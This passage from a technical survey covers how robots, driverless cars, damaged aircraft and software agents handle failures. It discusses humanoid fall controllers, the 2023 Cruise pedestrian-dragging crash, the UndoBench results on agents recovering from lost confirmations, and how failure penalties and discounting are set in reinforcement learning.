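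The protective controller usually pulls in the robot's legs so that the lower body lands first. In a sideways fall, it turns the robot to land on its torso with its head raised. It can also rotate the waist by 180 degrees, which a person cannot do. When Meng and colleagues tested it with a different walking controller, they had to retrain the predictor, but the protective controller worked unchanged and halved the peak contact force compared with damping.

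In physical tests, a real G1 was pushed, made to step off a 30 cm platform and tripped while running at 3 m/s. The peak impulse (force added up over time) over 100 milliseconds was 286.1 N·s with SafeFall and 367.1 N·s with damping. This 22.1% reduction is much smaller than the simulated reductions in force. The closest simulated measure, the largest impulse in a single time step, was 18% lower with SafeFall than with damping.

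These results may be compatible, because the ground has to absorb the robot's momentum however it lands. A softer landing spreads roughly the same impulse over more time, so the peak force can decrease much more than the impulse. The real test did not measure peak force, so it cannot confirm the 59% reduction. The absolute values are also hard to interpret, because 286.1 N·s would change a 35 kg robot's speed by about 8 m/s, while an object dropped from the robot's full height would land at only about 5 m/s.

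### One controller for balance, falling and recovery

SafeFall's protective controller learns only how to land, so it is poorly suited to a stumble the robot could still recover from. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the handover between controllers by using a single one, FIRM. It tries to keep the robot upright, softens the fall if that fails, and then gets the robot back on its feet.

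Xu and colleagues converted five videos of people falling and getting up into movements for the G1 robot. In simulation, the robot learned to reach a few key poses from each video, with penalties for collisions, changes in momentum and sudden changes in force. If it had copied only complete falls, it might have treated every stumble as a fall. The researchers therefore joined the early part of each fall to a later pose with the hips at a similar height, so that the robot could skip the rest of the fall and return to standing.

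Researchers trained a diffusion model on the resulting movements. The model generates a sequence of actions by starting with a random one and gradually removing noise. While the robot moves, another network selects the next key pose based on the robot's recent movements. In one test, the motors produced no torque for half a second, and the robot regained its balance without falling.

The evidence that FIRM softens falls is mixed. With FIRM, the robot's base accelerated less than when the motors went limp. But the peak force inside the joints was almost the same for all five versions that Xu and colleagues compared, with averages between 41 and 43 and standard deviations of 17 to 21. One of these versions followed the key poses without any damage penalties, so the penalties made no clear difference on this measure.

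Combining the tasks of falling and standing up lets the controller choose a landing that makes it easier to stand. How easily the robot can stand also depends on where it lands. In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to get up from beneath furniture and other obstacles, and it succeeded in 95 of 150 real-world attempts.

### Deciding which parts to protect

*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) also uses a G1 but gives priority to the head, torso and pelvis, adding a penalty for impacts on them. The controller learned to bend the robot's arms into a triangle that holds the body off the ground, which increased the contact force on the wrists. SafeFall does nearly the opposite, protecting the hands and using the torso to absorb the impact.

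The better choice depends on the robot. A G1 with expensive hands has good reason to land on its torso, while one with simple hands and delicate electronics in its chest should break its fall with its arms. Shi and colleagues also point out that losing any part of a commercial robot is costly, because the whole robot has to stop work until someone repairs it.

Their first reward functions encouraged the robot to brace itself with its arms. It learned to push its straightened arms against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. The functions rewarded a behaviour that usually prevents damage but did not penalise the damage it could cause.

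Shi and colleagues tested the final controller under 162 simulated conditions, including pushes of 350 to 750 N and broken leg motors. It produced lower contact forces than going limp, holding a fixed pose or keeping the normal controller on, but the robot's joints struck their end stops slightly harder than when it held a fixed pose. In the real-world test, the team switched controllers at the same moment a researcher pushed the robot, so fall detection was not tested.

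Strauch and colleagues based their weights on damage they had seen in earlier experiments with their 16.2 kg, 0.84 m tall robot. Most of the damage had been to the head, followed by the shoulders and elbows. They gave the head a weight of 4, the shoulders 3, the elbows 2, and the pelvis and legs 1. A 1,000 N force on the head therefore counts as much as 4,000 N on a leg, compared with 2,000,000 N on a thigh in SafeFall.

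Their controller also lets the user choose a final pose for the robot, either for visual effect or to make standing up easier. The reward mainly penalises impacts at first, then gradually gives more weight to reaching the pose. In one simulated experiment, Strauch and colleagues gave a battery on the robot's back a weight of 5. The 95th percentile of the force on the battery dropped from 3,322 to 811 N, but the average joint error in the final pose rose from 0.32 to 0.42 radians.

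The researchers repeatedly pushed the real robot over with a stick, and it showed no noticeable damage. However, it is much lighter than a G1, and it relied partly on external motion-capture cameras to estimate its movement. The system also cannot predict a fall.

### Stairs and uneven ground

Meng and colleagues state that SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. Its sensors measure the robot's own body, so it cannot detect whether an arm will meet the floor, the edge of a stair or empty space. They note that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage.

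In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) partly address this problem with VIGOR, a controller that uses a depth camera on the robot's head. They first trained a "teacher" controller that received exact information about the simulated ground. A second controller then learned to produce similar movements from the camera images and the robot's recent motion. When the robot falls towards stairs, it can reach out an arm to stop itself.

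In simulated falls on varied terrain, VIGOR got the robot upright in 91.3% of trials and FIRM in 22.1%. This comparison favours VIGOR, which had trained on most of these types of terrain, while Azulay and colleagues used FIRM without retraining it. A fairer comparison is with a version of VIGOR that had no camera, which got the robot upright in 80.6% of trials and kept it upright in 71.2%. The version with the camera kept it upright in 90.5%.

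A robot that stands up again may still have been damaged. In the real tests, with five trials per condition, the version without the camera sometimes stood up after hitting its upper body in a way the researchers classed as unsafe. The tests began only after the robot had tilted by 20 degrees, so they didn't show whether VIGOR could have prevented the fall earlier.

### Forces and actual damage

These controllers learn to reduce simulated forces, torques and impacts, which are proxies for damage. Records of broken parts and repair costs would measure damage more directly, but collecting them means breaking many robots. SafeFall's final controller still subjected joints to an average peak of 2.47 times their rated torque. Meng and colleagues consider this safe because motors can often briefly withstand three to five times their rated torque.

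In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a 42 kg humanoid robot with and without pads made of a material that is soft in normal use but stiffens on impact. Without the pads, the robot suffered severe failures after one or two dynamic falls, including cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed motors. The padded robot survived more than 30 consecutive falls without visible damage.

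Researchers simulated 1,300 falls to decide where to put pads on a robot, and compared the predicted impacts with the damage on scrapped robots. The two broadly matched, with most damage on the robots' sides and near the joints that stick out. This supports using simulation to find vulnerable areas, but it does not show how much force each part can take.

Damage can also accumulate over repeated falls. In another test, Wang and colleagues repeatedly dropped joint modules from 1 m, and unprotected modules failed after about 20 drops. The peak force in a single fall is therefore a poor measure of accumulated wear, and a controller that always lands on the same elbow may eventually break it. None of the reward functions above accounts for how many impacts a part has already taken.

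### People near the robot

The rewards also count only damage to the robot. A controller that swings out an arm to protect the head could hit a person nearby, and the reward would count only the force on the robot's arm. SafeFall cannot steer away from people in any case, because it has no sensors that detect them.

Padding can help without such sensors. On Wang and colleagues' robot, it reduced the maximum pressure when the arm struck a punching bag from 19.4 to 8.0 MPa. The pads also reduced the maximum pressure under the robot when it fell from 122.8 to 71.6 MPa. The punching bag test doesn't measure how badly the same impact would injure a person, and padding does little to protect a child from the weight of a robot landing on them.

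A robot can also change where it falls. *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) cites earlier work in which a small NAO humanoid altered its fall to avoid injuring people in front of it. The FAITH controller made a humanoid fall away from a region representing a person. Designers who combine steering the fall with reducing damage would have to decide how much damage to the robot is acceptable to protect someone nearby.

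## Acting after the failure

The harm can still grow after a robot has fallen or a car has hit something. The system must first notice the failure and work out the new situation. It must then choose between holding still and acting, call for help if people can provide it, and resume its task only when that is safe.

Even the first step, working out what happened, can be difficult. A car's sensors may register a collision without showing what the car hit. The only sign of damage to an aircraft may be that it responds unexpectedly to the controls. An error message may not show whether a software agent's last command took effect.

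### The minimal risk condition

Engineers usually design driverless vehicles to stop after a failure. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, describes a stable, stopped state that a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to in order to reduce the risk of a collision. How the vehicle stops depends on where it is and what has gone wrong. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed shuttle in a city with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might stop immediately.

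*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that a minimal risk condition only has to be a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, it does not have to be the condition with the lowest risk. The SAE document that defines the term states that safety is outside its scope.

Standards cover when and how to stop in more detail than whether the stopping place is safe. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies the manoeuvres that lead to a minimal risk condition and sets minimum requirements and tests for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to show that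 their systems pose no unreasonable risk.

Documents connected with the UN rules use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the rules set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the proposal, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. It could stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that in April 2026 the engineering body SAE noted that the reporting rules did not require a manufacturer to report a vehicle that stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way.

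### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A crash in San Francisco shows how a manoeuvre towards a minimal risk condition can injure someone. At 9:29 pm, an empty car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

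Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and the other by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 s | She crosses the Cruise car's lane while the car accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
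| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest with a rear tyre on her legs |

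Cruise's statement describes the first impact as unavoidable, but Exponent's analysis, as Koopman reports it, found that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. That would have required stopping from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet, a deceleration of about 5.2 m/s². At the 7 m/s² used in the earlier examples, the car would have had about 0.2 seconds to start braking. Its software predicted a collision only 0.41 seconds before impact, when it was too late to stop at that rate. Full braking at that point could still have cut the impact speed to roughly 11 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to act.

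### Why the car moved again

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Cruise had programmed it to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian but to pull over after a side impact, and the software classified this collision as a side impact. The car then drove forward at up to 7.7 mph and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

The software classified the collision based on where it had estimated nearby objects to be just before the impact. Its information about the pedestrian was poor by then, because it had stopped tracking her reliably after the Nissan hit her and the autonomous car's body hid much of the area near its bumper from the lidar.

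Other evidence pointed to a person under the car. The software had tracked a pedestrian a few feet away seconds earlier, and it had braked because it treated the unidentified object in its path as a possible person. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds, the left front wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's motion, but the software did not identify the cause.

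The pullover also offered almost no benefit, because it was meant to move the car to the outermost lane and the car was already there. According to Cruise, an error in its map kept the software from recognising this. Cruise calls the map error a contributing factor and the misidentified collision type the main cause.

In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) suggests that the rule may have been a response to the preceding months, when Cruise cars had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews and the company had faced heavy public criticism. The only reason given in the published report, which Cruise partly redacted, is the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition.

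Pulling over after a minor side impact is often sensible, because it keeps the car from blocking traffic or being hit again. Here, the car pulled over because it had mistaken the collision for a minor side impact, and this made the pedestrian's injuries worse. The rule that finally stopped the car didn't depend on a correct diagnosis, because it slowed the car whenever the wheels slipped, whatever the cause. Without that rule, the car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

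### Calling for help

The car requested remote assistance, but it was already pulling over when staff at a centre in Arizona connected, within about five seconds of the impact. They could not steer the car and did not supervise it continuously, so they could have prevented the dragging only if the car had stayed still until they approved its next movement. Koopman argues that this approval should be required after any collision that may involve a pedestrian. Before the car moves, the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under it, should be unambiguous.

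There is no record that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although the remote staff had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet. A bystander called about two minutes after the crash. Emergency crews arrived within eight minutes and used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep it still while they freed her. Cruise's incident team classed the crash as minor and raised it to the highest level only two hours later.

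By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise showed or tried to show regulators a full video but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections may have kept some regulators from seeing it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) traces events from the crash and the incomplete report to the CEO's resignation and General Motors' decision to close Cruise.

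*ODI Resume* (2025), the closing record from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, shows that Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise described the defect as an unwanted pullover after certain collisions, for example with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. It told NHTSA that a car with the new software "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident". The change addresses the injury caused by the pullover, but it would not have prevented the earlier injury from the collision.

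### Machines that cannot stop

A car can usually stay stopped while someone works out what happened, but a damaged aircraft has to keep flying, even though its usual model of how it responds to the controls may now be wrong. In *When Your Robot Breaks*, Schrum and Gombolay (2019) developed a controller that learns what still works while it tries to keep the aircraft safe.

Before any damage occurs, the controller uses a model of the aircraft to predict the result of each command and plan a few steps ahead. It compares each prediction with the sensor measurements. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the controller treats the aircraft as damaged and starts to learn a correction to the old model. Schrum and Gombolay chose this approach because learning a correction takes fewer examples than learning a new model.

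The controller learns fastest from commands unlike those it has already tried, but such a command may put the aircraft into a spin. In simplified form, the controller chooses the sequence of commands that maximises

information gained + λ × probability of returning to the safe flight envelope.

The safe flight envelope is the range of attitudes and altitudes in which the aircraft can keep flying normally. The controller may leave the envelope briefly, provided it is likely to return. The controller scores the information from each command by how much the command and its predicted result differ from the stored examples. The designers choose λ, which sets how much weight the controller gives to safety.

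Suppose a gentle turn has an information score of 2 and a 99% chance of returning to the envelope, while a sharp turn has a score of 5 and an 80% chance. If λ is 10, the gentle turn totals 11.9 and the sharp one 13, so the controller makes the sharp turn. If λ is 20, the totals are 21.8 and 21, so it makes the gentle one. Because the total is a weighted sum, the controller can accept a substantial risk in exchange for enough information. Schrum and Gombolay also describe setting a minimum probability of return. A minimum of 95% would rule out the sharp turn at any λ.

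The controller was tested on a simulated Boeing 747 with three kinds of damage. The envelope allowed 10 degrees of roll and pitch and 30 m of altitude either side of the target.

- **Loss of a third of the left wing.** The controller detected the damage within 0.1 seconds, learned a usable model in another 5 seconds and regained stable flight after about 10. The aircraft kept a roll of about 3 degrees to compensate for the missing wing. Without the deliberate search for information, it lost control before the model was ready.
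- **Loss of the vertical stabiliser and rudder.** The aircraft could still reach a target yaw angle of 3 degrees, and did so considerably sooner with the search for information than without it.
- **Loss of the ailerons**, the wing surfaces that control roll. The aircraft returned to its course faster than with the ordinary controller.

Safety and learning conflicted only mildly. On average, the controller could keep a 95% chance of safe flight while gaining more than 90% of the information it gained when it largely disregarded safety. It took 0.1 seconds to plan five steps ahead. An earlier method for damaged robots took 66 seconds to find a way to keep working, which is far too slow for an aircraft.

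These results come only from simulation, and Schrum and Gombolay could not prove that the controller keeps the aircraft stable. The simulated aircraft also flew at 50 m/s, well below the speed at which a real 747 lands. More seriously, the controller uses the model it is still learning to estimate its chance of returning to the envelope. The calculation assumes that the size of the model's errors is known, but this is hardest to know right after the damage. Early test commands should therefore be small, even if larger ones score better under the formula.

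A humanoid robot that has fallen can use the same idea under easier conditions. Staying on the floor carries little risk, so the robot can gently test each joint before it tries to stand.

### Undoing what a software agent has done

Unlike cars and aircraft, software can reverse some of its actions completely. Before a risky step, a program can save a copy of the current state, called a checkpoint. If the step goes wrong, the program restores the copy, which engineers call a rollback. This works well for files and databases that the program controls, but it doesn't undo a payment the program has already sent to a bank.

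When an action has effects outside the program's control, engineers use a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one. An agent that has booked a flight and then fails to find a hotel can cancel the flight. Compensation rarely restores the earlier state exactly. The airline may keep a fee, and a customer who gets a refund after three days may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. A compensating action can also fail, and the agent must then deal with that failure as well as the original one.

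*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. In its test set, cutting a software release tag is reversible and a bank transfer is compensatable. Paging an engineer on call is irreversible, because no later message can undo the interruption. Publishing a password is also irreversible, since people may have copied it before the agent takes it down, and so is deleting the only copy of a file. The only protection for irreversible actions is to avoid taking them wrongly.

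### A payment with a lost confirmation

Suppose an agent has to renew a subscription for $1,200. It sends the request and the payment service charges the card, but the network drops the confirmation. The agent sees only a timeout, which it would also see if the request had never reached the payment service.

If the agent tries again, the service charges the card a second time and the customer has paid $2,400. If it gives up, the customer has paid the right amount, but only because the first request happened to succeed. If the network had lost that request, giving up would have let the subscription lapse. The agent cannot determine which happened by reasoning more carefully about the error message, because the message doesn't contain that information.

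The agent could look up the account before it retries, if the service allows this. A more general solution is to make the request idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, while turning it up by 2 degrees is not. To make a payment idempotent, the agent attaches a unique key to the request:

1. The agent creates a key, say "renewal-99", and sends it with the request.
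2. The service charges the card and stores the key with the result.
3. The network loses the confirmation, and the agent sends the same request with the same key.
4. The service finds the key, makes no new charge and returns the stored result.

The customer pays $1,200 once. If the network had lost the first request, the service would not have found the key and would have charged the card on the second attempt, so the retry is safe in both cases.

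The method fails if the agent creates a new key for the retry, or if the service ignores keys. Sah and colleagues computed each key from the task, the tool and the details of the call, so an agent that restarts produces the same key. But if a task intentionally required two identical payments, the second would get the same key as the first and the service would ignore it.

### UndoBench

UndoBench measures how well agents based on language models handle such faults. It contains 36 workflows in eight areas, including payments, databases, cloud services and messaging. Sah and colleagues reserved 12 of these for the final test.

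An agent that fails after a fault may have been unable to do the task at all. To separate the two problems, the benchmark runs each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. Its main measure is the conditional recovery success rate,

number of pairs in which both runs succeed / number of pairs in which the normal run succeeds.

One check compares the final state of the simulated services with the goal. A second check covers the log of every change the agent caused, because a task can look complete even though the agent charged a card twice. The duplicate effect rate is the share of all pairs in which the agent made the same change more than once.

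In the main study, the fault was always a lost confirmation. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, ran 2,880 pairs. They completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the cases they could handle without it.

| Recovery method | Recovered | Duplicate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after any error | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Retry with idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% |
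| Retry guided by a local journal of calls | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The journal helped little because it recorded only what the agent had sent, not whether the service had acted on it. The version tested also could not query the services or take compensating actions.

Idempotency keys helped less than the payment example suggests because only three of the 12 workflows used services that supported them. In those three, the agents always recovered, up from 40% of the time for the subscription renewal. Three other workflows were already resistant to duplicates, for instance because the database rejected repeated changes. The remaining six had no protection. With only 12 workflows, the overall advantage of keys over plain retries was not statistically significant.

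The newer commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 80% of the normal runs, but with plain retries they recovered in only 21% and 22% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Gemini caused duplicates in 66% of its pairs.

Sah and colleagues then made the services in all 12 workflows recognise keys. With the same two commercial models, recovery rose from 33% to 97%, and the duplicates disappeared. Most of the 21 remaining failures happened before the agent called any tool. When confirmations were lost, changing the service therefore helped far more than changing the model.

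### Faults at other moments

The timing of a fault changes what the agent has to do. Sah and colleagues tested the commercial models on four multi-step workflows, with the fault occurring before, during or after the change. They also added a method that checks the service's state before retrying.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | During the change | After it, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
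| Retry after any error | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Retry guided by a local journal | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

An agent can safely retry if the fault occurs before the change begins. If the fault occurs during the change, it leaves a half-finished state that none of the simple methods can repair. An idempotency key, for example, prevents a single request from being applied twice, but it cannot complete or reverse a sequence of requests.

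Checking first let the agent recover from a half-finished change in only one of the four workflows, which switched a cloud service to a new version. The agent saw that the new version was already running, so it skipped the step of starting it and redirected the traffic. Knowing what is wrong helps only if the agent has a permitted way to fix it. In another workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further command to Git, the program that stores versions of code.

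In a separate result, the checking method recovered from a lost confirmation every time in the 11 workflows that the agents could complete normally, but this result looks better than it is. In seven of those workflows, the agent could not check whether the change had gone through, so it did not retry. That was always correct in this test because the first request had always succeeded. If the network had lost the request instead, not retrying would have left a bill unpaid or an engineer unaware of an emergency.

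UndoBench uses simulated services and only one fault per run, and Sah and colleagues added the checking method after the main study. Real failures often occur together, and a network problem that hides the confirmation may also block the check.

### Whether to stop or act

Stopping is the safer default if the stopped state is stable, a wrong action would be hard to undo, and better information will arrive soon. All three conditions held for the Cruise car after its first stop. The damaged aircraft, however, has no stable state to wait in and can get information only by acting.

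A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on for a car that has stopped in its lane after a collision. Let q be the probability that someone is trapped under it, and D the harm from driving on in that case. Let r be the probability that another vehicle hits the car while it waits for help, and S the harm from that crash. If moving removes the second danger and waiting removes the first, moving is better only when

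q × D < r × S.

Suppose D is 100. On a slow city street, a 30-second wait might carry a 0.1% risk of a rear impact with a harm of 20. Moving is then better only if q is below 0.02%. If one in a hundred collisions that the software classes as side impacts left a person under the car, q would be 1%, which is 50 times that limit. On an unlit motorway, the risk of a rear impact might be 10% and the harm 100, which raises the limit to 10%. A car that has scraped a barrier there, with no pedestrian in sight, should get off the road if it can.

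A rule that cars must never move after a collision would be too strict, because the car may have stopped on a railway crossing or be blocking an ambulance. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal for the UN guidance on behaviour after a collision, which includes an exception for vehicles that have to move before anyone can verify that the driving system still works. But that check would not have been enough for the Cruise car. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the car could have passed a test of its components while the pedestrian was still underneath. The check before moving also has to cover the car's surroundings.

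For software agents, stopping usually means sending no further commands. After a payment times out, pausing for a few minutes does little harm, and the agent or a person can use the time to look up the account. Stopping halfway through a change to a live database can be worse than finishing it, because customers may already be using the half-changed version. Designers can reduce this problem by building safe stopping points into the work, with a checkpoint at each and the irreversible steps at the end.

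The decision to resume also concerns other machines with the same software. Cruise kept its fleet on the road after the crash, which its CEO justified by calling the event an "extremely rare" edge case. Until the state suspended its permits three weeks later, its other driverless cars in California could have made the same pullover after a similar collision.

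## Training with a penalty for failure

SafeFall's landing controller and the braking controllers in *How to Brake?* learned from a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing at each moment. Training usually discounts later rewards. In continuous time, a reward that arrives after time t counts for e^(−t/τ) of its full amount, so a larger τ gives later rewards more weight. With τ = 1 second, a reward one second away counts for 37% of its full amount. Programs that work in steps instead multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. The value of a state is the highest discounted total that any controller can collect from it, and an optimal controller achieves this total.

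To teach a controller to avoid failure, engineers commonly subtract a penalty p from the reward when the system enters the failure set. They usually choose p by trial and error. If p is too small, the controller may do better by collecting some reward and then crashing.

### When a penalty is large enough

Massiani and colleagues prove that, in their setting, some finite penalty is always large enough. Above that threshold, an optimal controller avoids failure from every viable state and does the task as well as any safe controller could. Larger penalties keep both properties. The proof relies on these assumptions:

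- The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- The reward has an upper and a lower limit.
- A system that enters the failure set stays there.
- From any unviable state, failure follows within a fixed time T_f, whatever the controller does.
- The controller is exactly optimal for the penalised reward.

A safe course never incurs the penalty, so however large p is, the value of a viable state cannot drop below what its best safe course is worth. Every course from an unviable state incurs at least p × e^(−T_f/τ), so a large enough p pushes the values of all unviable states below those of all viable ones. An optimal controller then never crosses from one to the other. In continuous time, the paper gives a penalty that is always sufficient:

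p* = (Rτ − V_min) × e^(T_f/τ) − Rτ,

where R is the highest reward per unit of time in any unviable state and V_min is the lowest value of any viable state under safe control.

Because of the exponential term, a controller that gives little weight to the future needs a much larger penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes a similar argument for systems that work in steps, with a penalty C at every step after the failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, C must exceed 1/γ^H − 1 to make that action worse than a safe one, where γ is the discount factor. For H = 100, this threshold is about 1.7 with γ = 0.99 but more than 37,000 with γ = 0.9.

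The time limit T_f excludes many standard models. In a model where motion varies smoothly with the state, a system that starts just outside the viability kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. One common model of walking contains states from which a robot takes infinitely many steps to fall. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are useful for control but wrong about this detail, because real robots and people fall much sooner.

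### The robot on the shelf

The paper's example is the robot that drives back and forth on a shelf. The shelf has length L, the robot drives at speed v, and a fall from the ledge lasts T_f. The reward deliberately favours failure, since the robot loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf and gains 1 per unit of time while it falls. At the far end of the shelf, the reward is zero.

A robot at the ledge has two courses worth considering:

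- driving to the far end, worth −τ(1 − e^(−L/(vτ)))
- falling, worth τ(1 − e^(−T_f/τ)) − p × e^(−T_f/τ)

The robot stays on the shelf if the first is greater than the second. Solving for p gives

p > τ(2 − e^(−L/(vτ))) × e^(T_f/τ) − τ.

With τ = 1, L = 1 and v = 0.2, the threshold penalty is about 4.4 for a fall that lasts 1 unit of time. Driving to the far end is worth −0.99. With a penalty of 4, falling is worth −0.84, so the robot drives off the ledge, as it does from any starting point within about 0.32 of the ledge. With a penalty of 5, falling is worth −1.21, so the robot stays on the shelf. If the fall lasts 3 units of time, the threshold rises to about 39, although the crash is no worse.

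Looking further ahead helps only up to a point. For the shorter fall, the threshold is 27 with τ = 0.25 and 4.4 with τ = 1, but it approaches 6 as τ becomes very large. A far-sighted robot gives full weight to the five units of time it would spend driving to safety at a loss, which makes falling compare more favourably.

The size of the penalty needed also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at the target point, any positive penalty was enough. When they gave it a reward of 1 for being near the right height at any speed, it needed a penalty of 111, because it could collect the reward on its way to a failure. A reward that instead discouraged high speeds and strong thrust required a penalty of 136, because it also discouraged some safe courses.

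### Penalising the first unviable state

Massiani and colleagues advise engineers to penalise the earlier of two unviable states when one leads to the other. For the robot on the shelf, this means applying the penalty when it crosses the ledge instead of when it hits the ground. Discounting then no longer shrinks the penalty during the fall, and the threshold becomes τ(2 − e^(−T_f/τ) − e^(−L/(vτ))).

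| Duration of the fall | Penalty needed at the ground | Penalty needed at the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 39 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 295 | 1.99 |

Engineers rarely know where the boundary of the viability kernel lies. If they penalise a walking robot whenever it tilts by more than 20 degrees, but it can still recover at 25, it will learn to avoid safe movements. If they set the limit at 40 degrees, the penalty comes late but still before the impact, which is better than penalising only the impact.

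An early penalty also gives the robot no incentive to soften the crash, because once it has crossed the ledge, it has incurred the penalty whatever it does next. A system that can still influence its landing needs a second penalty that depends on how badly it lands.

### Why a discounted penalty favours delay

The theorem applies only to controllers that start from viable states. From an unviable state, every course of action leads to the penalty, and discounting favours the one that delays it longest.

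Making the penalty proportional to severity is not enough to correct this. Massiani and colleagues do not give an example, but their discounting can be applied to two hypothetical crashes. With τ = 1, an immediate crash of severity 2 has a penalty of 2, while a crash of severity 4 one unit of time later has a penalty of 4 × e^(−1), or about 1.5. The controller chooses the later crash because its penalty is smaller, even though it does twice as much harm.

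A system trained with discounted penalties will accept a crash up to e^(t/τ) times as severe if it happens t units of time later, where τ is the time constant of the discounting. For example, if a humanoid robot makes 50 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a fall by one second multiplies the penalty by 0.99^50, or 0.61. The robot would therefore accept a fall up to 65% more damaging to stay up for another second. A discount factor of 0.999 reduces that to 5%.

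*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives the same rule for decisions in economics, biology and machine learning. An agent that discounts the future should postpone a loss as long as the loss grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. If that always holds, the agent postpones the loss for ever, a result the paper compares to runaway debt. Suppose τ = 1 and the harm grows continuously at a rate of 0.5. After 4 units of time, the harm is 7.4 times as great, but discounted back to the start, it counts for only 14% as much as the original harm.

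Increasing the penalty does not help either, because the penalties for both crashes grow by the same factor. *The Weakest Link* (2026) trains language models to reason within a limit on worst-case cost by raising the penalty without bound. It proves that the best policy then almost surely respects the limit, provided that this policy has a finite value. If no policy can respect the limit, every policy has an infinite penalty, so the guarantee fails and the penalty no longer distinguishes a mild violation from a severe one.

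### Removing the preference for delay

One fix is not to discount severity. The two crashes in the example then receive penalties of 2 and 4, and the controller chooses the milder one. If each run ends at the first failure, the total penalty stays finite.

Before failure is certain, however, delay has value. A delayed failure may never happen, because the wind may drop or a pedestrian may step aside. Training that ignored timing would penalize a crash now and an equally bad crash in ten years equally. Engineers can therefore apply discounting during ordinary operation and leave severity undiscounted once failure is unavoidable.

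A separate protective controller makes this division simple. It trains on short runs that start from unviable states, and its score depends only on the harm at the end of each run. The nominal controller keeps its own reward and discounting.

Engineers should not automatically lower the nominal controller's penalty when the protective controller improves. Suppose a fall from the shelf lasts 3 units of time and causes damage of 40, so they set the penalty to 40, just above the 39 needed to keep the robot from driving off. They then fit an airbag that cuts the damage to 10. If they also lower the penalty to 10 and retrain the robot, it will drive off the shelf. The penalty used to deter a failure may therefore need to differ from the number used to rank failures by severity.

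A third option is to penalize each moment of delay. Tannira and Bettencourt show that a large enough penalty for waiting reverses the preference for delay, as when people choose to get an unpleasant event over with. In the example with severities 2 and 4, a penalty of more than 0.84 per unit of time makes the controller choose the milder crash now. But if the severe crash came first, a penalty of more than 5.2 would make the controller choose it to avoid waiting. The delay penalty therefore needs careful tuning, unlike an undiscounted severity penalty.

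### Random disturbances

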